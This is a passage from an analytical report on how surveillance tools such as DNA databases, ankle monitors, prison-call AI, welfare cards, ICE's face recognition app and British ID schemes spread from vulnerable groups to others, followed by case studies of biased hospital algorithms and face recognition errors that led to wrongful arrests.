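Britain went further than the United States in keeping DNA, then partly reversed its policy. In 2001, police in Sheffield arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known as S., and a man named Michael Marper in separate cases. Neither was convicted, but the law let police keep their DNA permanently. British courts upheld this, but in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping innocent people's profiles indefinitely was a disproportionate intrusion into private life, according to the Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the judges noted that England, Wales and Northern Ireland seemed to be the only places in the Council of Europe that allowed indefinite retention.

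After Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 2012, the government deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles of innocent people and destroyed 7,753,000 stored samples, according to a minister's statement reported in the Center for Genetics and Society's *1.7m DNA Profiles Cut From Database*. YourGenome's *The UK National DNA Database* adds that some of the deleted profiles were children's.

That is the largest reversal in any of these cases, and it helped exactly the people whom the later extensions had brought in. It did much less to limit collection. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025) explains that police still check every arrested person's profile against unsolved crimes, even if they have to delete it afterwards. In the year to March 2025, the database gained 335,933 profiles from individuals and lost 157,392. By September 2025 it covered an estimated 6.2 million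 people, according to a parliamentary answer by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) in *Biometrics*. Even after the deletions, that is equivalent to about 9% of the population, a larger share than in the United States.

In the United States, arrestees generally have to ask for their profiles to be removed. Federal law requires the FBI to remove a profile if the person sends in a certified court order showing an acquittal, a dismissal or a failure to bring charges in time. A migrant who spent two days in a border station and never saw a judge would struggle to get such an order.

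### Ankle monitors

Electronic monitoring is older than DNA databases. In 1983 Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ordered a man on probation to wear an electronic ankle bracelet. This is usually considered the first court-ordered use of electronic monitoring. The early devices could only detect whether the wearer was near his home telephone. Later ones used satellite positioning to track the wearer's location all day.

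Judges already had wide powers to set the terms of probation and bail, so courts could extend monitoring without much new law. They began ordering monitors for defendants awaiting trial, and in 2006 Congress made monitoring compulsory for federal defendants released before trial on certain charges involving children. Immigration authorities started a monitoring programme in 2004 for people waiting for a decision on whether they could stay, including asylum seekers. One of the main contractors, BI Incorporated, originally tracked dairy cattle and later moved into tracking offenders.

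The Vera Institute of Justice, a research group that wants fewer people in jail, estimated that about 254,700 American adults were under electronic monitoring in 2021. Criminal courts and corrections agencies accounted for 150,700 of them and ICE for almost all the rest. These totals include people tracked by phone apps, such as ICE's SmartLINK, as well as by ankle devices. ICE later moved back towards ankle devices. In a June 2025 memo reported by The Washington Post, it told staff to fit them to people in its monitoring programme whenever possible. About 24,000 of the programme's 183,000 participants wore one at the time.

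Britain also tagged offenders before it tagged migrants. In 2022 the Home Office began a trial of GPS tags on up to 600 migrants who had arrived by small boat or other irregular routes. The Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, found in 2024 that the trial had broken the law because the Home Office hadn't properly assessed how intrusive it was.

Ankle monitors were briefly used outside criminal and immigration control during the Covid pandemic. In 2020, courts in Kentucky ordered them for a few people who had been told to isolate and refused. Hong Kong put wristbands on arriving travellers, including its own returning residents, but these worked through a phone app and had little connection to the monitors used in probation. Neither practice outlasted the quarantine rules.

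In more than forty years, the monitoring bracelet has moved mainly from one group with little power to another. That fits the earlier prediction about tools that take an official's time for each person and that voters would hate to wear. Most people now carry phones that record where they go, but the phone industry would have sold them even if Judge Love had never ordered a bracelet.

Whether the harm spread with the monitors depends on what would have happened to the wearers without them. A defendant who would otherwise be in jail is better off with a monitor, but an asylum seeker who would otherwise have waited at home without one is worse off. The asylum seeker may also have trouble finding an employer who doesn't assume the bracelet means a criminal record.

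### Prisoners' telephone calls

Securus Technologies, one of the largest American prison phone companies, routinely records calls. The Intercept reported in 2019 that prisons in several states were using Securus software to build databases of prisoners' voices, so that guards could verify who was speaking on a call. Some prisoners who refused to enrol lost access to the phone. The company advertised the underlying voice recognition as the product of military research into finding terrorists' calls. If that is true, the technology is a late example of the boomerang.

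In late 2025 Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the company had also trained language models on its recordings to detect crimes that people were planning or thinking about. Scripps News reports that the models draw on years of prisoners' texts, phone calls and video calls, and that the tool had been in early use for about a year. One model, intended for use in Texas, was trained on seven years of calls from the state's prisons. Futurism's *Collect Call* reports that the company's data also comes from local jails and ICE detention centres.

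The software also monitors the people prisoners talk to, usually partners, parents, children or friends, who live in the general population and haven't been convicted of anything. Both parties hear a notice that the call is recorded, but Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* points out that prisoners and their relatives probably don't know the recording may be used to train AI. To avoid the system, a mother would have to refuse all her son's calls. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, complained that the company was "actually charging them while collecting their data".

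Such a tool would be less reliable on ordinary phone calls if planned crimes were rarer among the general public. Suppose, with invented figures, that one call in 10,000 involves a planned crime, and that the model catches every one of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. If planned crimes were ten times rarer among the general public, the same model would produce about 1,000. That is a reason for phone companies not to buy the tool, though a government that wanted leads might accept the errors.

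None of these reports names a buyer outside prisons, jails and immigration detention. But Securus has previously sold police a tool that was used on people outside those places. In 2018 The New York Times reported that a service the company marketed to corrections officers and police could locate almost any mobile phone in the country within seconds. The service came from the prison phone market, where officials wanted to locate the people prisoners called. A Missouri sheriff had used it to track a judge and several state highway patrol officers, none of whom was in a vulnerable group. The sheriff could do this because Securus did not properly check that users had a warrant. After the story broke, the large phone companies cut off the location data.

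### Welfare cards in Australia

The American benefit card that Dorothy described to Eubanks didn't spread beyond poor people, but Australia tried to extend a stricter version much further. In 2007, after an inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children, the federal government announced an emergency intervention in the Northern Territory. It included income management, under which officials set aside half of a person's welfare payments to be spent only on essentials such as food, rent and clothing. This applied to people in 73 designated Aboriginal communities, whether or not they had children or had ever misspent money. Parliament suspended the Racial Discrimination Act to allow it.

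To make the scheme less discriminatory, Parliament restored the act's protection in 2010 and extended income management to the whole territory, with rules that didn't mention race. The scheme now covered young people and others who had been on benefits for a long time, although most of those covered were still Aboriginal. In 2012 the government extended it to five disadvantaged places outside the territory, including Bankstown in Sydney and Logan near Brisbane, but it covered far fewer people in those places.

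A tougher version, the cashless debit card, began in 2016 in Ceduna, South Australia, and soon afterwards in the East Kimberley in Western Australia. It set aside 80% of a person's payments and blocked alcohol and gambling purchases. The mining billionaire Andrew Forrest had recommended such a card in 2014 for nearly everyone of working age on benefits. The government didn't go that far, but in 2019 it extended the card to Bundaberg and Hervey Bay in Queensland, where most people required to use it were not Aboriginal. Users there described the same embarrassment at the checkout, and the same trouble paying cash for second-hand goods, as people in the first communities.

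The card became an issue in the 2022 election, when the Labor Party warned that the governing coalition might put old-age pensioners on it. The coalition denied this, and there was no firm plan to do so, but the warning reached many voters who had never expected limits on how they could spend their own money. The national auditor also found that officials had not shown the card was achieving its aims. Labor won, and Parliament voted that September to abolish the card. It ended in March 2023, by which time about 17,000 people had been on it.

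Most of them could leave income management. In the Northern Territory, however, people who had switched to the cashless card went back to compulsory income management, with a new card that worked in more shops. In 2024 about 30,000 Australians were still under some form of income management, more than the repeal had released. Most lived in the territory, and about four in five were Indigenous, the group the policy had first applied to. That year a parliamentary human rights committee recommended making the scheme voluntary.

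### How far each tool went

| Tool | First group | Later groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA databases | Convicted sex offenders | Other convicts, arrestees, detained migrants, some protesters | Wide spread; partly reversed in Britain |
| Ankle monitors | People on probation | Defendants awaiting trial, asylum seekers | Sideways spread, from one group with little power to another |
| AI analysis of prison calls | Prisoners | The people they call | Spread under way, no known sale outside custody |
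| Welfare spending controls | Aboriginal communities | Other benefit claimants in selected places | Reversed for most later groups, kept for most of the first |

None of the four tools has reached most of the general population. This weakens the spread claim, because these tools are well known partly for having spread, so if anything they should make the claim look stronger than it is. DNA databases came closest, but they took more than thirty years to expand from sex offenders to Ben.

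The tools did reach new groups, though, and often with enough warning for someone to act. Ankle monitors took about 21 years to get from Judge Love's courtroom to American asylum seekers. The 2005 law on detainees' DNA was not used on a large scale until 15 years later. A lawyer for migrants who had watched what courts were doing to people on probation would have had a fairly good idea of what was coming, though a lawyer for homeowners would have learned much less.

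The two reversals also had different causes. S. and Marper won because a court decided that the state should not treat unconvicted people like convicts, so the ruling did not remove convicts' profiles. In Australia, pensioners and other voters could imagine being put on the card themselves, which was enough to end it in Bundaberg but not to end compulsory income management in the Northern Territory.

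## Identification tools that began with migrants

Governments have often used identification tools on migrants first, because they have to tell foreigners from citizens to control immigration. Officers can't tell who is a foreigner just by looking, so they tend to check citizens too when they look for foreigners. DNA collection and electronic tagging followed a different order in the United States, where officials used them on offenders long before they used them on migrants.

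The United States and Britain have both extended, or tried to extend, identification tools from migrants to citizens. American immigration agents began scanning citizens' faces in 2025 without any new law. British governments have planned an identity scheme for citizens twice this century and dropped it both times.

### How Mobile Fortify works

Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app of US immigration agents, grew out of an airport system. Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to record the faces and fingerprints of foreigners entering and leaving the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built the Traveler Verification Service, which compares a traveller's face with photographs the government already holds. *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint that Illinois and Chicago filed in January, describes the limits on that system. American citizens could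 refuse the photograph, and if they agreed, the agency kept it only until it had confirmed their identity. A 2023 directive required the department to test face recognition for bias and barred officers from acting on a face match alone. The department rescinded the directive in or before February 2025.

Agents had the Mobile Fortify app on their phones by June 2025. The public learned of it that month from a leaked email instructing ICE staff to use it on people whose identity they did not know. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service. If nothing matches, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture the person's fingerprints, which the app compares with the government's largest biometric database. 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* reports that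 after a match, the agent sees the person's biographical details and whether there is an order to remove them from the country.

The limits that applied at the airport were not carried over to ICE. ICE's own privacy document says that people have no opportunity to decline. The department keeps every face image and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that matched no record.

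Street searches are also harder to get right. At a boarding gate, the system can compare a face with those of the few hundred people booked on the flight. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. With 300 passengers, it would produce a false match about once in 3,300 searches. With 250 million records, which is roughly what the department says a related app can search, it would produce about 250 false matches in a single search. Designers can make the software require a closer resemblance, but it will then miss more correct matches. A phone picture taken on a dark street makes both kinds of error more likely.

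After agents had started using the app, the department's public inventory of its AI systems listed several safeguards as unfinished, including an impact assessment, an independent review and a way to appeal, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told him a match was "definitive" and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. If agents follow that rule, someone the app misidentifies has no good way to prove the mistake on the spot.

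The photographs behind these tools come from ordinary travellers as well as migrants. According to the Illinois complaint, the Traveler Verification Service uses pictures from US passports, visas and earlier border inspections. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the number of face images in the government databases behind the app at more than 1.2 billion. So a family that renewed its passports for a holiday may have added photographs to a system that agents now use to find people to deport. The general public's data was used to identify migrants before the scanning extended to citizens.

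That makes it harder to say which group the tool was used on first. The airport cameras photographed tourists and business travellers as well as poorer migrants, and few of them were vulnerable in any relevant sense. The version that can lead directly to arrest was first used on people whom agents suspected of being in the country illegally.

### Citizens, observers and protesters

The Illinois complaint describes three citizens whom agents scanned or photographed in 2025. Jesus Gutierrez was walking home from the gym in Chicago without identification when two agents stopped him. He told them he was a citizen. They put him in their car, handcuffed him and scanned his face before accepting that he was telling the truth. In Aurora, masked agents stopped two teenagers riding bicycles near their high school. One said he was 16 and a citizen, and didn't have his school card with him. An agent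 asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy. Agents also pulled over a man driving to work. He said he was American, and they photographed him with his hat off.

No court has tested this plaintiff's allegations, though ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reports on footage of agents scanning minors. Even if the allegations are all accurate, they describe harm that spread fairly narrowly beyond migrants. According to the complaint, Latinos were the main targets of the warrantless arrests in the same operation, so agents probably stopped many of these citizens because they took them for migrants. Gutierrez was also harmed less than a migrant would have been. He lost some time and dignity, and the government will keep a picture of him until about 2040, but it could not deport him.

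His case also shows how the app weakens a freedom that citizens already had. Americans don't have to carry identity papers, but Gutierrez could get out of the car only after the app had identified him by his face.

Agents chose the next group because they were watching immigration officers at work. Observers in Minnesota and Maine said officers photographed their faces and number plates, and often knew their names and where they lived, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. One observer in Maine filmed an agent who mentioned "a little database". Two women there sued in February 2026, saying that agents had threatened to put them on a terrorist watchlist.

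Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told Congress that no database was tracking American citizens. OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) quotes the women as responding that, if such denials are true, the agents were lying about a database to frighten people. Observers have a reason to stay at home next time whether or not the database exists.

The best evidence came from the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the department had used face recognition on protesters. He said it had identified people outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in Newark, New Jersey, who had also been at protests in Oregon. NPR does not report that he named the app, but Bloomberg News had already found that agents used Mobile Fortify's databases while detaining protesters. It is hard to see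 how officials could have made the match without keeping some record of who was at the Oregon protests. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the denials "playing semantics".

In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three citizens sued the Department of Homeland Security in California. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges a secret policy of recording people who peacefully observe agents, and quotes a memo that told staff to "capture all images, license plates, identifications". EPIC's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* (2026) also alleges that the department retaliated through Global Entry, which gives approved travellers faster passage through passport control. That harm would be unusual in this history because migrants without papers don't have Global Entry.

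Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) appeared less than two weeks after the leaked email became public. If its headline was right, people had only days to learn from what was happening to migrants before ICE used the app on protesters, so a warning could have done little for the protesters.

Mobile Fortify has spread to protesters but is still far from being used on everyone. Agents had used it more than 200,000 times by June 2026, according to an ICE official's conference remarks reported by 404 Media that month. If each scan was of a different person, agents had scanned about one in 1,700 American residents. SAVE, by comparison, had checked more than 65 million voters. An American who looks white to an immigration agent, lives far from an enforcement operation and doesn't go to protests is very unlikely to be scanned, although their passport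 photograph may be in the database.

But a small number of scans can affect many people if the scans make them afraid to watch officers or to protest. The observers in Maine were filming officers in public, which is one of the main ways people learn how those officers treat migrants. If observers stop filming, the harm to migrants becomes harder to see, and so does any early warning it might give.

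### A version for local police

The Task Force Module could spread face scanning much more widely. It is an app for local police who enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf under 287(g) agreements, named after their section of the law. FWD.us (2026), a group that campaigns for immigration reform, counts 135 of these agreements in January 2025 and 1,372 a year later, across 1,169 agencies. Under one type of agreement, the task force model, officers can make immigration arrests during their routine work. The government had let that model lapse in 2012, soon after the Justice Department found that sheriff's deputies in Maricopa County, Arizona, were racially profiling Latinos. NPR reports that about 1,300 agencies now take part in the task force model, or roughly one in fourteen of the country's police agencies.

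An officer with the app photographs a person, and the app compares the face with more than 250 million records, including visa records and records from the Traveler Verification Service. It then shows the officer an instruction either not to detain or arrest the person for ICE, or to contact ICE with a reference code. The local officer sees less than a federal agent would, but the department still attaches the location to the photograph and keeps it for 15 years, and nobody has to tell the person about the search. According to ICE's own privacy document, officers won't know anyone's citizenship beforehand and may photograph Americans.

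Whether police are using the app is less clear than the document suggests. The document gives the launch date as 24 September 2025, but Biometric Update found that ICE's privacy office approved the app the next day as a project in development. In November 2025 CBP released an app called Mobile Identify, which 404 Media thinks is the same app under another name, and it soon disappeared from Google's app store. In June 2026 NPR took the launch date as a sign that police already had the app. 404 Media, which had obtained the document through a records request, wrote that it was unclear when or if they would get it.

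If local police do get the app, it could reach people whom immigration agents have no reason to look for. Local police spend much of their time stopping drivers, and Texas's highway patrol is among the forces that have joined the programme. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project asked whether an officer needs any suspicion before scanning a face, or could walk around photographing anyone nearby. The document is unclear on this. A rule that required suspicion would mostly limit scans to people who seem foreign, but without one, scanning could become a normal part of a traffic stop.

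The department told NPR that its methods are constitutional, that ICE, like other law enforcement agencies, uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties, and that its local partners should have the tools they need to support mass deportation. The comparison with other agencies has some merit. Many American police forces already use face recognition, and an officer who can quickly confirm that someone is a citizen may release him sooner, as happened to Gutierrez. But most police searches start from a picture connected with a crime, while here officers use the search to decide whether there is anything to investigate.

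### Lawsuits that came too late

By the start of December 2026, no court in these cases had ruled on whether Mobile Fortify is lawful. On 30 November, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the Illinois lawsuit. She said she did not condone the administration's actions, but that the state and city lacked standing (the right to bring the case). Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) explains that many agents had left Illinois by the time the state sued, about four months into the operation, so any future harm was speculative. The state and city have until 1 February to try again with claims about policies that agents are actively enforcing.

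The Maine women moved faster but also lost at first. The *Order denying TRO* (2026) records that they asked for an emergency order to stop the department from collecting and keeping their biometric data in response to their observing its agents. The judge refused in March. According to WGAN's *Judge rejects emergency relief request from two Maine woman suing DHS*, he thought such an order would probably be unenforceable, but that the case raised serious constitutional issues that a court should take time to consider. Court papers listed in Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* show that the women amended their complaint in April and have also sought a longer-lasting order.

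The courts have had trouble keeping up with the scanning, but they have not approved it. Immigration agents can bring an app to a city, use it for a few weeks and leave before anyone has prepared a case, and the people they scanned may never learn that the government has their picture.

Congress has not restricted the technology either. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify. Six Democratic lawmakers later proposed a bill that would restrict it and abolish the version for local police. In June 2026, that bill and others to limit the technology were still pending, and Republicans controlled both chambers.

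### Identity cards in Britain

Parliament introduced Britain's last universal identity card in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, not because of migrants. By 1950 about 39 government agencies were using it, an early example of function creep. That December a policeman stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, for speeding and asked for his card, but Willcock refused to show it. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

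The next scheme did start with foreigners. In November 2008 the Home Office began issuing biometric cards, holding a photograph and fingerprints, to foreign students and people on marriage visas. Other migrants from outside Europe followed. Ministers presented the cards as the first stage of a national scheme. Parliament had already passed the law for the next stage, the Identity Cards Act 2006, which provided for a card and a central register for citizens.

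Anyone who followed the foreigners' cards in 2008 could therefore clearly see what the government intended for everyone else. This early warning was unusually good because the people running the scheme had published the timetable.

Most British citizens never got an identity card. Ministers wanted to make the card compulsory first for workers at Manchester and London City airports, but pilots' unions objected, and in 2009 the home secretary made it voluntary for citizens. People in Greater Manchester could buy one for £30, and about 15,000 Britons got one. The Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats both promised to scrap the scheme in the 2010 election. Their coalition's first bill became the Identity Documents Act 2010, which cancelled the citizens' cards without a refund and required the government to destroy the register.

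Foreigners kept their identity cards, which were called biometric residence permits. The coalition government had practical reasons for keeping them, since Britain had signed up to European rules on a common biometric permit and foreigners need some way to show they are allowed to live and work in the country. But if people had objected purely on principle to the state holding fingerprints, they would have objected to it holding foreigners' fingerprints too.

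### Digital ID, announced and scrapped

By the end of 2024 most residence permits had expired, and the Home Office was moving their holders to online records called eVisas. A migrant who wants a job gives the employer a code, which the employer uses to look up the record on a government website. If the website fails or shows the wrong details, the migrant has no card to show instead.

In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that would have put citizens in a somewhat similar position. He said nobody would be able to work in the United Kingdom without one, and promised it by 2029. The stated purpose was still to control migration, by making illegal work harder. Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026), and in January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory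 part. Workers would still need a check, but could use other documents.

The government kept building the rest. On 10 June, Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026) announced that senior figures from companies and charities would help deliver the system. After Starmer fell from power, a spokesperson for his successor, Andy Burnham, said on 18 July that the new government would shelve the whole scheme and put the time and money into problems such as the cost of living. New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) gives the estimated cost as £1.8 billion over three years.

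This was only a partial victory for the people who signed the petition, because the same announcement said that right-to-work checks would remain mandatory for all employers, who can already carry them out digitally. The rules were due to widen on 1 October to cover gig, agency and contract workers, according to *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October* (Croft, 2026), published on the website of a company that sells such checks.

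Private companies are also taking over some of what the government had planned to do. Burt (2026), in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, describes checks by certified firms as close to mandatory. In September, pubs and shops in England and Wales began accepting digital ID as proof of age, though customers can still show a driving licence. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that has long opposed identity cards, said it was helpful to have several ways to prove identity, but wanted the government to ensure that digital ID didn't become compulsory in practice. If enough employers and landlords come to prefer the app, refusing it will become inconvenient even though no law requires it.

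### "No Pass Laws Here!"

Most of the warnings in this history came from people who already knew the outcome, so the early warning from the group "No Pass Laws Here!" is more useful. The group campaigned in Britain in the 1980s against passport checks in hospitals and benefit offices. Concern about these checks had grown after 1982, when the government introduced hospital charges for overseas visitors and staff needed a way to work out who should pay. The group's name referred to the South African laws under which police could demand a pass from any Black person.

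As a forecast, the name implies that checks on foreigners would increase inside the country, and that black people would bear the burden whether or not they were foreign.

The first part of the prediction came true. From 1997 employers risked prosecution if they hired someone without permission to work. The Immigration Act 2014 introduced landlord checks and restrictions on bank accounts, and from 2017 English hospitals had to charge many overseas patients before treating them. The first of these measures came 15 years after 1982 and the landlord checks more than 30 years after, so the group was right about the direction but could not tell anyone when to act.

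The second part came true as well, in the Windrush scandal. Thousands of people had come legally from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries before 1973, often as children, and had never needed papers. When employers, landlords and hospitals began asking for documents, some lost their jobs, homes or medical care, and the government wrongly deported others. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the document checks led some landlords to discriminate, but ruled the landlord scheme lawful.

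A stronger forecast, that everyone would end up carrying a pass, would so far be wrong. British police still can't demand identity papers from any passer-by, and citizens have no card. But the checks have reached almost everyone. An employer who checks a new worker's documents properly is protected from a fine, and official guidance tells employers to check all applicants in the same way to avoid discrimination. A British graduate starting a first job therefore shows a passport like any other applicant.

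The graduate can meet this request in a minute, but a 60-year-old from Jamaica without a passport could lose their career over it. The check spread to the general population but most of the harm did not, so a white British voter who ignored the group's warning would have lost very little.

There are few records of failed forecasts or of tools that never spread, so one group's correct forecast doesn't show how often such groups are right.

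### Why voters stopped the card and not the app

Three differences between the British card and the American app probably matter, and they match the theoretical conditions for stopping a tool described earlier in this report.

The British schemes were easy to see because citizens would have had to apply for something and the press could report a cost in billions. Mobile Fortify is less visible because it runs on phones that agents already carry. The public learned about it from a leaked email, and about the plan for local police from a document on ICE's website with the filename "developerPrivacyPolicy".

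The 2025 ID would also have affected British voters directly, because every working adult would have needed it. Most Americans will never meet an immigration agent, and many who dislike the protesters may be glad that someone is identifying them.

Finally, the first British scheme needed an act of Parliament, which its opponents could campaign against and, after an election, repeal. The American department used powers it said it already had. It removed its own restrictions on face recognition without a vote, so its critics had to turn to the courts.

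Comparing two countries can't show which of these differences mattered most, especially as the countries also differ in their politics and courts. Comparing measures within Britain is more helpful. The cards for foreigners and citizens were equally visible and both rested on acts of Parliament, but only the foreigners' card survived. Checks by employers and landlords also survived, though Parliament approved them openly and citizens go through them too. Both surviving measures placed little burden on the average voter. This suggests that a measure's survival depended mostly on how much it burdened voters themselves, and that visibility and legislation helped mainly by letting voters see that burden.

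If so, Americans are more likely to resist face scanning when it starts to inconvenience people who have nothing to do with immigration. The Task Force Module might do that if police begin to photograph drivers at ordinary traffic stops and some drivers have to wait while an officer sorts out a false match. But if the app works quickly for nearly everyone with a passport photograph on file, most drivers would hardly notice it, and the government could keep their pictures for 15 years without losing many votes.

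## AI failures that appeared first among vulnerable people

A face-scanning app can't harm ordinary drivers until the police decide to use it on them. A shared defect can cause wider harm without any such decision, because everyone is already exposed to it. Possible examples in AI come from hospital software, face recognition, chatbots, faked images and the job market for graduates.

### How to tell a shared defect from a group's own circumstances

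Researchers can test whether a defect that harmed one group also affects other people by changing one thing at a time. They can first keep the system the same and put other people in the position of those it harmed. If the system fails them too, the defect is shared. Researchers can then repair the suspected fault and see whose results improve. If the repair helps only the original group, the fault was probably specific to that group.

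Many faults affect only the group in which they appear. Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position*, argue that large AI models often fail marginalised people because developers have too few examples of them, and that this causes errors in tasks ranging from translation to hate speech detection. They present no new data, but one of their examples is the voice assistant that misunderstands regional accents. That fault doesn't affect people with a standard accent, and fixing it doesn't help them.

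A defect that could harm anyone can still leave most people unharmed. Old lead paint would have poisoned any adult who ate it, but few adults did. So it also matters how often other people encounter the conditions in which the system fails.

### Patients who were sick but cheap

Many American hospitals offer their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to identify who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these programs, using the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital and records of how ill each patient turned out to be. Patients with scores in the top 3% entered the extra-help scheme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8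 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The makers had designed the program to predict each patient's costs in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, although it had no information about race. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the cost gap, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, mistrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

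White patients can face some of the same obstacles. Suppose, with invented figures, that two white men have diabetes and heart failure. One sees several specialists, and his care costs $15,000 a year. The other lives hours from the nearest clinic and puts off going, so his care costs $6,000. The program would rank the second man well below the first, though he is just as sick and probably needs a nurse's help more. Using cost as a stand-in for need gives too low a rank to anyone whose spending is low for their state of health.

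To estimate the harm to Black patients, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The share would rise less in a real program, which would have to predict illnesses that the researchers could already see. In versions of the algorithm that the team trained itself, Black patients got 14.1% of the top places when it predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

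The same experiment suggests that predicting costs missed a lot of illness in general. The highest-scoring 3% of patients had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions when the program predicted illness, but only 10.5% when it predicted costs. The published figures don't break this difference down by race, and part of it probably comes from the sicker Black patients who moved up in the ranking. Ranking the white patients alone by both methods would show how much they lost when the program predicted costs.

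The software also referred patients with scores in roughly the top half to doctors, who decided whether to enroll them. This gave doctors a chance to correct the scores, but they hardly changed the outcome. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random from each band of scores.

Changing what the program predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a measure that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, addressed the same problem with a statistical tool for choosing what to predict, and found that the tool could identify the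 least biased measure from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

The software scored everyone from the start, so the harm to Black patients gave no advance warning of harm to others. Black patients' losses were the first to be measured because the researchers compared patients by race. If the researchers had compared patients by distance from a hospital, they might have found losses among people in remote towns first.

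### Face recognition and the wrong suspect

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then greatly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The fault looks group-specific, since fixing it could hardly improve results for lighter-skinned men.

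Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. The best evidence on recognition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software submitted by companies. Its first large study found that most algorithms performed differently across groups. Accuracy has since improved greatly. In March 2026, the leading program missed about one in 500 true matches between police mugshots when set to allow one false match in a million.

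The gaps between groups have not closed in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best programs in March 2025, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. In the most extreme comparison, the top program wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, compared with about once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

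A large ratio between two groups' error rates can matter very little when both rates are tiny. If phone unlocking failed once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, nobody would notice. But NIST measured these gaps on good-quality photographs like those in visas, and police often start from a blurred still. If errors are much more common with poor images and the ratio persists, people in the group with the higher error rate are in real danger.

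People in the industry think the gap is smaller in practice. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that his firm finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also describes the gaps among top-ranked programs as very small. The federation found that some companies had cut their ratios over several years while others' ratios had grown, which suggests that a company can reduce the bias if it is determined to.

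The first known wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches were mostly of Black Americans. By February 2025, six of the seven known victims were Black, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people. At least eight of them are Black and at least three are white, according to news reports on the individual cases. Black people make up about 14% of the country's population, so they are still heavily over-represented.

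The list looks different when sorted by date of arrest. Seven of the first eight people arrested, between February 2019 and February 2023, were Black. The exception was Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother from Oklahoma who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She was the fourth person arrested, in June 2021, but her case was the last of the 14 to become public, almost five years later. The six people arrested after the first eight include at least two white people, Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, and a Black man, Trevis Williams.

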